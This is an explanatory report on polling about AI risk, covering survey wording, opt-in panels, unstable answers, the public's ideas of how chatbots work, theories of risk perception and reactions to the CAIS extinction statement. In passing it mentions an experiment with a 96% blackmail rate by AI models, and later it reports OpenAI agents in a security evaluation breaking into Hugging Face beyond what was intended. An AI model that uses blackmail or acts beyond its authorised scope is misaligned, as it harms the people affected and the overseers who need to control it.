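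The answers a survey offers matter as much as the question. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another of the five surveys in Roser's comparison, asked what impact AI would have on the US over the next ten years. 39% said negative, 18% said positive, and 35% chose an equal mix of the two. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good had no middle option, and 34% gave the positive answer. The questions differ, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference, but a campaigner on either side could choose the more helpful figure without misquoting anyone.

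People who give a middle answer about AI may still have an opinion. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of those surveyed, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Half the sample also rated AI "somewhat beneficial" for society, the middle of five options. Many of these people probably hold the coherent view that AI will do a lot of both harm and good.

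A short description of AI can also change what respondents imagine. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. About three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine something hostile, but its own survey also offered a finer scale of answers, which may explain part of the gap.

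### Who answers the questions

Roser left out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, usually for small rewards. He gives the example of an opt-in poll on whether the Holocaust is a myth, in which one in five Americans under 30 agreed that it is. Pew put the same question to a probability sample, and 3% agreed.

Careless answers alone could produce much of that gap. Suppose 3% of people hold some view, and one respondent in ten clicks "agree" or "disagree" at random to finish sooner. Half of these careless respondents will click "agree", which adds five points, so the poll will show nearly 8%. If 64% of people hold the view, the same carelessness lowers the result only to about 63%. Opt-in polls are therefore most misleading about rare opinions and about small groups such as people who expect extinction within ten years.

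Many polls about AI come from such panels. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) describes its sample as drawn from an opt-in panel and matched to the population, and CBS News (2026) used YouGov for its AI poll in May. Matching and weighting can correct for age, sex or education, but not easily for a panel whose members spend more time online than the general population. This seems to matter little when most people share an opinion. In a YouGov (2026) poll in May, 71% said AI was advancing too fast, seven points more than in AP-NORC's probability sample four months later.

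### What people bring up by themselves

Pollsters can ask people how they feel about AI (a prompted question) or, without mentioning AI, ask what dangers they can think of (an unprompted question). In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory used an unprompted question, asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 7% included AI. The Observatory's figure for the Netherlands was 11%.

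Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

When YouGov gave British respondents a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI, almost twice the share that named it unprompted in an open survey. But a smaller share chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted, probably because YouGov's respondents chose about two items on average, while nearly everyone in the open survey wrote down three. That difference should have lowered AI's share too, which makes its rise more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may never have thought of AI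 as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it listed, or that they may have thought of it but not said so for fear of looking silly.

These figures are now out of date. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking its question in the United States, each time surveying about 300 people on Prolific, an opt-in site where people take part in studies for pay.

| When | Share naming AI among three possible causes of extinction |
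|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

With random samples of 300, chance could throw each of the last two figures off by about five points, so a ten-point rise is larger than chance would usually produce. The Observatory doubts that the 34% means much by itself, since some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously. The figure also includes people who wrote "robots" or "computers", and someone who has to fill three spaces may write "AI" in the last one without being worried about AI. The rise is more believable than the 34% itself, because these flaws were presumably about the same each time. But Prolific's users may have become aware of AI faster than other people, because they earn money from small online tasks that AI can increasingly do.

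The rise does suggest that the idea has become familiar. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Only about one in eight of the Observatory's participants brought up AI unprompted at the time, so most of the people who expressed concern may not have had the danger in mind until they read the question.

People can think a danger is likely without treating it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said that extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up over 90% of those who thought extinction likely. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also not believe what they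 told the pollster, or may believe it but think politicians can't do anything about it.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and repeated several policy questions. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

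Converse tested whether people were changing their minds by looking at a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. If opinions were drifting, the answers from 1956 should have predicted those from 1958 better than those from 1960, since people had had less time to change. They predicted both equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions that never changed, while the rest answered more or less at random each time. He called these random answers non-attitudes. People gave them because an interviewer was waiting and they did not want to seem ignorant.

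Non-attitudes are easy to miss because random answers cancel out. If as many people switch from "concerned" to "not concerned" as switch the other way, the total stays the same, and the public looks settled even when many people are guessing. When YouGov repeated its extinction question in November 2023, 43% were concerned, close to April's 46%, but those totals don't show how many individuals had changed their answers.

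To find out how settled people's views are, a pollster has to question the same people again, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did in 2026. It interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. Their two answers about AI's impact on the US had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means that it predicts the second perfectly. Under Converse's model, some people always repeat their answer and everyone else picks at random in the same overall proportions. The correlation then equals the share of people who repeat, so about 64% would have a fixed view and 36% would be guessing.

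The model is too simple for a five-point scale, on which someone who moves from "very negative" to "somewhat negative" has hardly changed their mind. The calculation also leaves out about 150 of those interviewed, presumably because they were unsure at least once, and this makes the public look more settled than it is. But the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.66, when people reported how often they had used AI in the past month, which is a fact about their own behaviour. Most people's general feeling about AI therefore seems to be a real attitude. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, where there is more reason to expect people to guess.

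An unstable answer can also be a change of mind. Annenberg's question about building data centers locally had a correlation of only 0.55, but opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and random answering does not move a whole population in one direction. With only two interviews, Annenberg cannot separate guesses from changes of mind person by person, as Converse could with three. The question "How concerned are you?" is also vague, and Christopher Achen pointed out in a 1975 reply to Converse that vague questions make people with firm opinions look fickle, because they interpret the wording differently each time.

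Researchers can also test what people know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Daily AI users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%.

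People who score poorly on tests of knowledge can still hold meaningful opinions, just as passengers who can't explain how a wing works still know they want somebody to inspect the plane. Lack of knowledge matters more for narrower questions, where a sensible answer depends on detail, and people more often say they are unsure. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 33% were not sure. 30% were not sure how AI would affect competition with China, compared with 9% for its impact on the US as a whole.

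### Outside the United States

International surveys rarely cover extinction or loss of control in the same detail. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, and its main headings are general sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and concluded that attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived. Among people under 35, an average of 52% said AI made them nervous and 56% said it excited them, so at least some felt both, as many Americans do.

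Polling on extinction goes back further in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons choosing AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points in 2023. The CAIS statement was in the news at about that time. The nearest international evidence on political priorities is a 2025 Gallup survey of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. People most often named the economy as their country's biggest problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

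### Which findings hold up

The belief that AI is moving too fast has held up under the most checks. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Still, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. Smaller shares than in AP-NORC's poll said "about right" or "too slowly". If many of the people who say "too quickly" were guessing, some of them should have chosen "not sure" instead. The surveys were seven months apart, so comparing them is not a clean experiment. Majorities of both parties also said "too quickly" in AP-NORC's poll.

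Concern about human survival is also widespread, but this does not show that most people expect a catastrophe, and few put AI high among their political priorities. The concern is also becoming less evenly spread across political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives.

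Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, but support for a pause depends on what other options a poll offers. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Quinnipiac's poll also let people choose a slowdown. 47% chose that, and 30% chose the option closest to a pause, so 77% wanted companies to go slower or stop. People who would be content with a slowdown may well support a pause if a poll offers nothing milder. Few polls justify saying that most Americans want a halt, and CBS found that they do not.

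Trade-off questions test whether people still support a policy when it means giving something up. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. Rutgers offered a harder choice, between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and people preferred strict regulation by 59% to 25%. But "innovation" is abstract. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of people expected AI to be good for medical research, by far the most hopeful answer across the 13 areas it covered. A pollster who wanted to know how firmly Americans support a slowdown could ask whether they would accept waiting longer for new treatments.

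## Where do people's ideas about AI and its dangers come from?

Polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but seldom why. Part of the answer is that everyone has a rough idea of what AI is and how it works, and infers from it what could go wrong. Psychologists call this idea a mental model. A mental model can guide behaviour even when it is wrong. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it far up to warm a room faster, and end up overheating it.

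### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about chatbots. Punya Mishra (2026), a professor at Arizona State University, reanalysed the data in the blog post *How do people think AI works?* Of those polled, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew what happens after someone types a question. The first two columns below give the poll's results, and the other two give the likely consequences of each belief about how chatbots work.

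| What a chatbot does when it answers | Share who chose this | What would seem likely to go wrong | What "losing control of AI" would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Some entries are false or out of date | Very little, since a database has no aims and does nothing until someone searches it |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | It writes fluent answers that are false | It depends what else the person knows |
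| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | The script contains a mistake | A programmer's error, which the programmer can fix |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | The human is careless or dishonest | A problem with the staff |

The correct answer is that chatbots predict words. Only 28% chose it, barely more than the 25% expected if everyone had guessed at random among the four options. But the respondents weren't guessing at random, or the wrong answers would have been about equally popular. Many of them think of a chatbot as a more polite search engine. This is partly reasonable, because many chatbots do search the web before they answer, and some respondents may have had this in mind.

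Another question in the poll, about how AI systems learn to write, matters more for understanding loss of control. Only 39% said that they read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until the output scores well. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, so it can include habits that nobody chose, and there is no single line to delete to remove them. If programmers wrote the rules instead, a system could do only what people had put into it, so any harm would come from someone's decision or mistake and could be fixed by changing the rule. Someone who knows how training works can at least follow the argument that a system might pursue aims its developers did not intend.

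A person who knows that chatbots guess words can conclude that they are harmless. To see why others disagree, that person also needs to know that developers connect these models to other software, so the words can be commands that send an email or run a program. A more accurate picture of AI therefore helps people understand the argument that it is dangerous, but they may still reject it.

Using chatbots does not reliably correct misconceptions about how they work. In the Searchlight poll, only 27% of regular users said that chatbots guess words, while 44% said that they use a database. Of all respondents, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up, and people who never used AI did slightly better than users (52% to 49%). College graduates and frequent users were more likely to know how AI learns. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey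 of 960 Americans on the opt-in site Prolific, participants named a wide range of risks in different situations. The survey also suggested that people can be good at using these tools while unaware of harmful ways companies develop them.

People also lack words for what chatbots do. *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that people interviewed in the United States and India fell back on human verbs such as "thinking" and "reading". These verbs invite people to judge the machine as they would a person, by asking what it feels or wants. Someone who decides that it feels nothing may then conclude that it cannot be dangerous.

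According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers who take the mental-models approach argue that a warning helps people if it connects with their own idea of what causes the harm. The standard notice under a chatbot, that AI can make mistakes, does not describe a cause. A reader who thinks the chatbot looks up answers in a database will probably take the notice to mean that some entries are wrong. A campaigner has to explain training to this reader before discussing loss of control.

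### Why some people dismissed the extinction warning

In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it sorts the comments of the 31.2% in the new sample who disagreed, somewhat over 300 people, into themes, with some comments containing more than one.

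| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Changes in the environment will wipe us out much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | AI needs careful monitoring, but it won't kill everyone |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
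| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | Without emotions, AI has no reason to take over |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | The people who worry have watched too many films |

The comments about control and capability come directly from how people picture AI working. One person said they did not fully understand AI and asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer running it. But at most 14% of those who disagreed gave either reason. Many more made a judgement about priorities or timing that someone who understands machine learning very well could also make, so teaching people how models work would not address those objections.

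The CAIS statement may have prompted many of the comments about priorities, because it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a number of people objected to that comparison. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support action to reduce the risk. Among those who disagreed with the statement, younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), and climate change came up often.

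Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated "not yet" as a complete argument. The argument also needs a premise, such as that dangerous AI is a long way off or that there will be time to respond when it comes. One respondent had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that everybody was still here 39 years later. Other comments were about the AI of 2023, and the people who made them might answer differently now.

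All of these people gave their reasons after they had answered. Someone who rejected the statement on instinct, or because it sounded hysterical, may have typed the first respectable reason that came to mind. An experiment could help to separate real reasons from rationalisations. Researchers could take people who say that AI only does what programmers tell it, explain to a random half of them how AI is trained, and ask everyone about the statement again. If that belief led people to reject the statement, some of those who heard the explanation should change their answer. If they accept the explanation and then give a new objection, the belief probably mattered little. Rethink Priorities left open whether correcting such beliefs would reduce opposition.

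### What worries people most

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, asked 403 Americans recruited online how much each of 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. They worried most about misinformation (including deepfakes), scams and manipulation, and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth. Superintelligence was among the 12 problems that clearly worried people less than the top three, although its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned". The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin.

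The leading worries are mostly about what people do to each other with AI. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics surveyed adults in June 2026. Asked about AI's negative effects, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime. People can understand deception and theft without knowing how AI works because they are already familiar with both.

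People answering from a list like this can't choose a worry the researchers left out, a problem that Rethink Priorities' open question avoids. The Clearer Thinking list had no item for the environmental effects of data centers or for children seeing unsuitable content. It also described only harms, so it could not show how people weigh harms against benefits.

It found that people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between any two worries was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A participant who was very concerned about plagiarism was likely to be concerned about armed drones too, though the two have little in common. Perhaps many people start from a general feeling about AI and apply it to each danger someone mentions. Some of the correlation may only reflect how people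 fill in forms, because some tend to tick "extremely" whatever the question.

How much participants thought they knew about AI did not predict their concern (correlation −0.06). This is weak evidence about the effect of actual knowledge, since daily users in the Rutgers survey felt far better informed than others but scored about the same. Age, education, income and politics did not predict overall concern either. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more worried, but all these traits together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

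Participants worried more about society than about themselves, with 55% highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. One explanation is that people learn about society's troubles from the news, while their own experience of AI is mostly harmless. Another is optimism bias, the tendency to think that misfortune happens to other people. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) found this bias among 300 Italian workers, who on average thought themselves less exposed to cyber threats than others of the same age and computer skills. IT workers were more confident of this than the rest.

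### Dread and unfamiliarity

Engineers usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that definition, one accident that kills a thousand people is no worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each. Most people do not react that way, and from the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and others tried to find out what they react to. They asked people to rate many hazards on scales such as voluntary to involuntary or new to old, and looked for scales that went together. Slovic described two main dimensions:

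- *Dread* is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and imposed on them.
- *Unknown risk*, or unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to take effect, and when scientists do not seem to understand it well.

Nuclear power is the standard example of a hazard that scores high on both dread and unknown risk, the two factors in Slovic's model. Extinction caused by AI should score even higher, because it would kill everyone, including people who never used a computer, and experts disagree about it. The model therefore seems to predict that people will find AI very risky.

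Carbone and colleagues tested the model in April 2025. They asked 300 workers to rate seven digital threats for overall risk, and then on nine scales for dread and unfamiliarity. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was the only threat to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Yet the workers rated it and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky overall, and malware and the theft of identities and passwords as the most risky.

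The model did better at explaining differences between people. For each threat, workers who dreaded it more also rated it riskier, whereas unfamiliarity made little difference. AI's low rating may be due to what the researchers asked about. They defined generative AI by what it can create and gave ChatGPT as an example, so participants were probably judging a useful product and comparing it with crimes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research on other technologies that consistently finds people see the more useful ones as safer. A question about superintelligence might have produced a very different result.

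The model also has critics. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that repeating a flawed method does not make its results valid. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that in American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the nine standard measures did not always group into dread and unfamiliarity. The two dimensions are useful for describing what can make a danger seem worse, but they do not predict well how worried a given person will be about AI.

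Unfamiliarity explains recent opinion particularly poorly. If people feared AI because it was strange, their fear should have eased as they got used to it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Opinion improved over part of that period, but then it worsened. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, the highest in the series, although familiarity had grown in every age group. Among all adults, Semafor reports, the share was nearly four in ten, up from 31% a year earlier.

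People's views on AI policy vary with how risky they think AI is. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants chose between possible schemes for regulating AI. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity much more strongly preferred schemes that put safety ahead of innovation. Perceived risk made less difference to how, and at what level, they wanted AI to be regulated. Making people more worried may therefore increase demand for safety without helping them decide which rules would provide it.

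### How news makes a danger seem larger or smaller

The radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and turned many people against nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain how an event can have consequences so far out of proportion to its direct harm.

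The social amplification of risk framework compares society to a stereo receiver. An event sends out signals, which pass through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, government agencies, activists and groups of friends. Each station picks out some of the signals, strengthens or weakens them, adds its own interpretation and passes on the result. People then act on what they have heard, for example by protesting, boycotting a product or demanding new laws, and these reactions become news too.

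Serious hazards can also arouse little public interest. Kasperson and colleagues give radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt as examples. Information about a risk can be filtered out before any journalist is involved. In 1984, when the public was intensely concerned about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure to the pesticide EDB, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol also exposed many people. The public therefore heard about the cancer risks from EDB in food and water, but not in the air.

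Amplification can help society correct risk assessments that are too narrow, according to Kasperson and colleagues, who deny that there is a "true" risk from which the public's view departs. After Three Mile Island, people knew more about how well the industry managed its reactors, which a death count does not measure. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since an incident that hurts nobody may still reveal that a company cannot control what it has built. But people can judge that only if they hear the important details, and the 96% blackmail rate from Anthropic's experiment was often repeated without the conditions that produced it.

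The framework is hard to test because it fits both strong and weak reactions, and its creators did not claim that it could predict which would occur. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as some critics' fear that dramatic talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich investigated this in 2025 with three online experiments. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain were shown different portrayals of AI risk. Participants who had just seen apocalyptic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems such as discrimination and job losses, and these worried people more than the speculative scenarios did. A short exposure in an experiment cannot show what years of such coverage would do, but the result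 counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

Much less research traces how a person's view of AI develops. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers AI built for particular tasks. It identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences on perceived risk, but finds little systematic work on how these perceptions form.

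### Personal use and fiction

Chatbots are now the technology people most often associate with AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind, about three in ten mentioned chatbots. Using them has not made the public optimistic. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reports that half of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, but only 16% expected AI to be good for society. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found a similar pattern in Britain, where half the population used AI every week despite their worries.

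Comparing users with non-users cannot show how using AI changes people's opinions of it, because people who dislike AI are less likely to try it. Comparing experts with the public has the same problem. In an earlier Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to benefit the country over the next two decades, compared with 17% of the public. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it.

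Personal use is good evidence about some of AI's dangers but poor evidence about others. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference learns that it can be unreliable, but learns almost nothing about whether AI will displace clerks in another city or whether a much more capable system would accept correction. The respondent who brought up Siri was drawing a conclusion about future AI from a weak product, and someone whose chatbot is always polite could make the same mistake.

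In the Pew survey, only 8% thought first of robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Films make it easy to imagine a machine turning on its makers, but they also give sceptics a reason to laugh at the idea, as a few of Rethink Priorities' respondents did. They may teach people to expect a hostile robot, and so to overlook the argument that a system with no ill will could cause harm because people are in the way of its aims. None of this shows how much films affect opinion. To find that out, researchers would have to show a film to a random half of a group and compare their views with the other half's some weeks later.

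### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. This was a real case of AI agents going beyond what their developers intended, so one might have expected it to alarm people as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did.

Quinnipiac provides the clearest comparison because it asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives both before, in March, and after, in September. The share expecting more harm than good hardly changed, going from 55% to 53%. The large rise had come earlier, with an 11-point increase between April 2025 and March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

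Other polls point the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey of September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The two pollsters' results do not necessarily contradict each other. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, which a break-in at a software company hardly affects, while people judging how serious AI's risks are might well have the break-in in mind. People worry more about society than about themselves, so their answers to a question about society may also change more with the news.

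But even if concern did rise, the break-in may not be the reason. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction spread online on September 8, between the incident and these polls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its survey to "a series of warnings" that week. The break-in may also have made the warnings more effective. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of them was responsible.

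Opinion was also changing before July. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. But a similar figure in polls by YouGov (2026) barely changed between September 2025 and February 2026. Most of the rise may have come in the summer of 2025, or the two pollsters' results may differ because of their questions and samples.

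The timing of a change in opinion can mislead people about its cause. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" rose by about one point a month up to March, and at that rate it would have reached 61% by September. The actual figure was 53%, so someone who trusted the trend could claim that the break-in reassured people. Hardly anyone would believe this, but the claim that a rise in concern after July must be due to the break-in rests on the same kind of reasoning, because both depend on a guess about how opinion would have changed without it.

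Questioning the same people before and after an incident would provide better evidence. Annenberg could return to the adults it had interviewed twice in 2026, ask who had heard about the break-in, and check whether their views had changed more than other people's. This would still not be an experiment, since people who follow AI news may differ in other ways, but it would rule out the possibility that the pollster had reached a more anxious group.

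It would also help to ask people what they thought had happened, because two people could both say they were "very concerned" and their answers would look the same in a poll, even if they understood the attack differently. A person who believes that programmers write an AI's rules might conclude that somebody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and want that person punished. Someone who knows that models are trained might think the system did something nobody had told it to do.

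## How far do people follow experts, companies and parties?

Few people who heard about the Hugging Face break-in could judge for themselves how serious it was, but they could see who was alarmed by it. An elite cue is a signal, such as alarm, from an expert, official, company leader or party that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. Messages from experts and other elites, such as the CAIS statement, depend on these cues.

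### Why people use cues

Following a cue can be a sensible way to decide. In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals for insurance reform, all long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia questioned voters as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like those who knew the details well. The cue helped even people who disliked the industry, since they could vote against what it supported.

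In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that people believe a speaker when they think the speaker knows something useful and wants roughly what they want. If they doubt the speaker's motives, they may still believe a claim that others can check, that would bring a penalty if it were false, or that requires some sacrifice from the speaker. Because trust depends on what the audience thinks of the speaker, an audience that is wrong about the speaker's knowledge or motives will be misled.

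John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how cues affect a whole population. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it, so the chance of a change is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once it is received. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also recognise and reject those from the other side. People who pay little attention receive few messages but accept most of them.

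Suppose politicians start warning about AI. Attentive people have a 90% chance of hearing a warning, and inattentive people 20%. Anyone who hears one has an 80% chance of accepting it, or 10% if they recognise it as the other party's. These invented figures give the following shares of people who change their minds.

| | Leaders of both parties warn | Only Democratic leaders warn |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrats | 72% | 72% |
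| Attentive Republicans | 72% | 9% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 16% | 16% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 16% | 16% |

People who follow politics most closely move furthest toward their leaders' position when those leaders agree. If the leaders split, these people split too, while people who pay little attention hardly notice. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties largely supported the war, support was highest among the best-informed. By 1970 the leaders were divided, and so were well-informed liberals and conservatives.

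### Who agreed with the CAIS statement?

The CAIS statement was close to a pure expert cue, since it gave no argument. Three surveys from 2023 and 2024 asked people whether they agreed with its wording.

| Who answered | When | Number | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, from an opt-in site, adjusted to match the population | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters, online | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
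| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | about 40% |

The 59% comes from Rethink Priorities. The 70% comes from a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. AIPI announced the result in a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The release's figures need some care, because it gives both 83% and 86% as the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The students' answers come from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024).

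Harvard students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement than those who had not, which is evidence against attributing the low Harvard figure to the students' education. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap as large as the one Hirabayashi and colleagues found would arise by chance in only about one in 200 surveys. The class may have persuaded students, or those who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. Age is a more likely reason for the low figure. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group, although a majority of them still agreed. The surveys also sampled such different groups that the fall from 70% to 40% is not good evidence of a trend.

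Agreeing with the statement takes very little understanding of AI. It includes no probability of extinction, no account of how it would happen, and no request that anyone give something up. Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. People with such different estimates can all endorse the statement, but they would probably disagree about almost any actual policy.

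People may also agree with the statement without accepting its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Six weeks before that survey, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. It estimated that 42% would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. In polls collected by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, most people agreed with the statement, but fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue. A pollster could check whether people understood what they were endorsing by asking them to explain how AI might cause extinction, or what they would give up to make it less likely.

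### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of the three surveys compared people who knew the statement's signatories with people who didn't, so the results cannot show how much the famous names mattered. A survey experiment could measure this by giving everyone the same statement, but telling one random group that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed it, telling another that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had, and giving a third no names.

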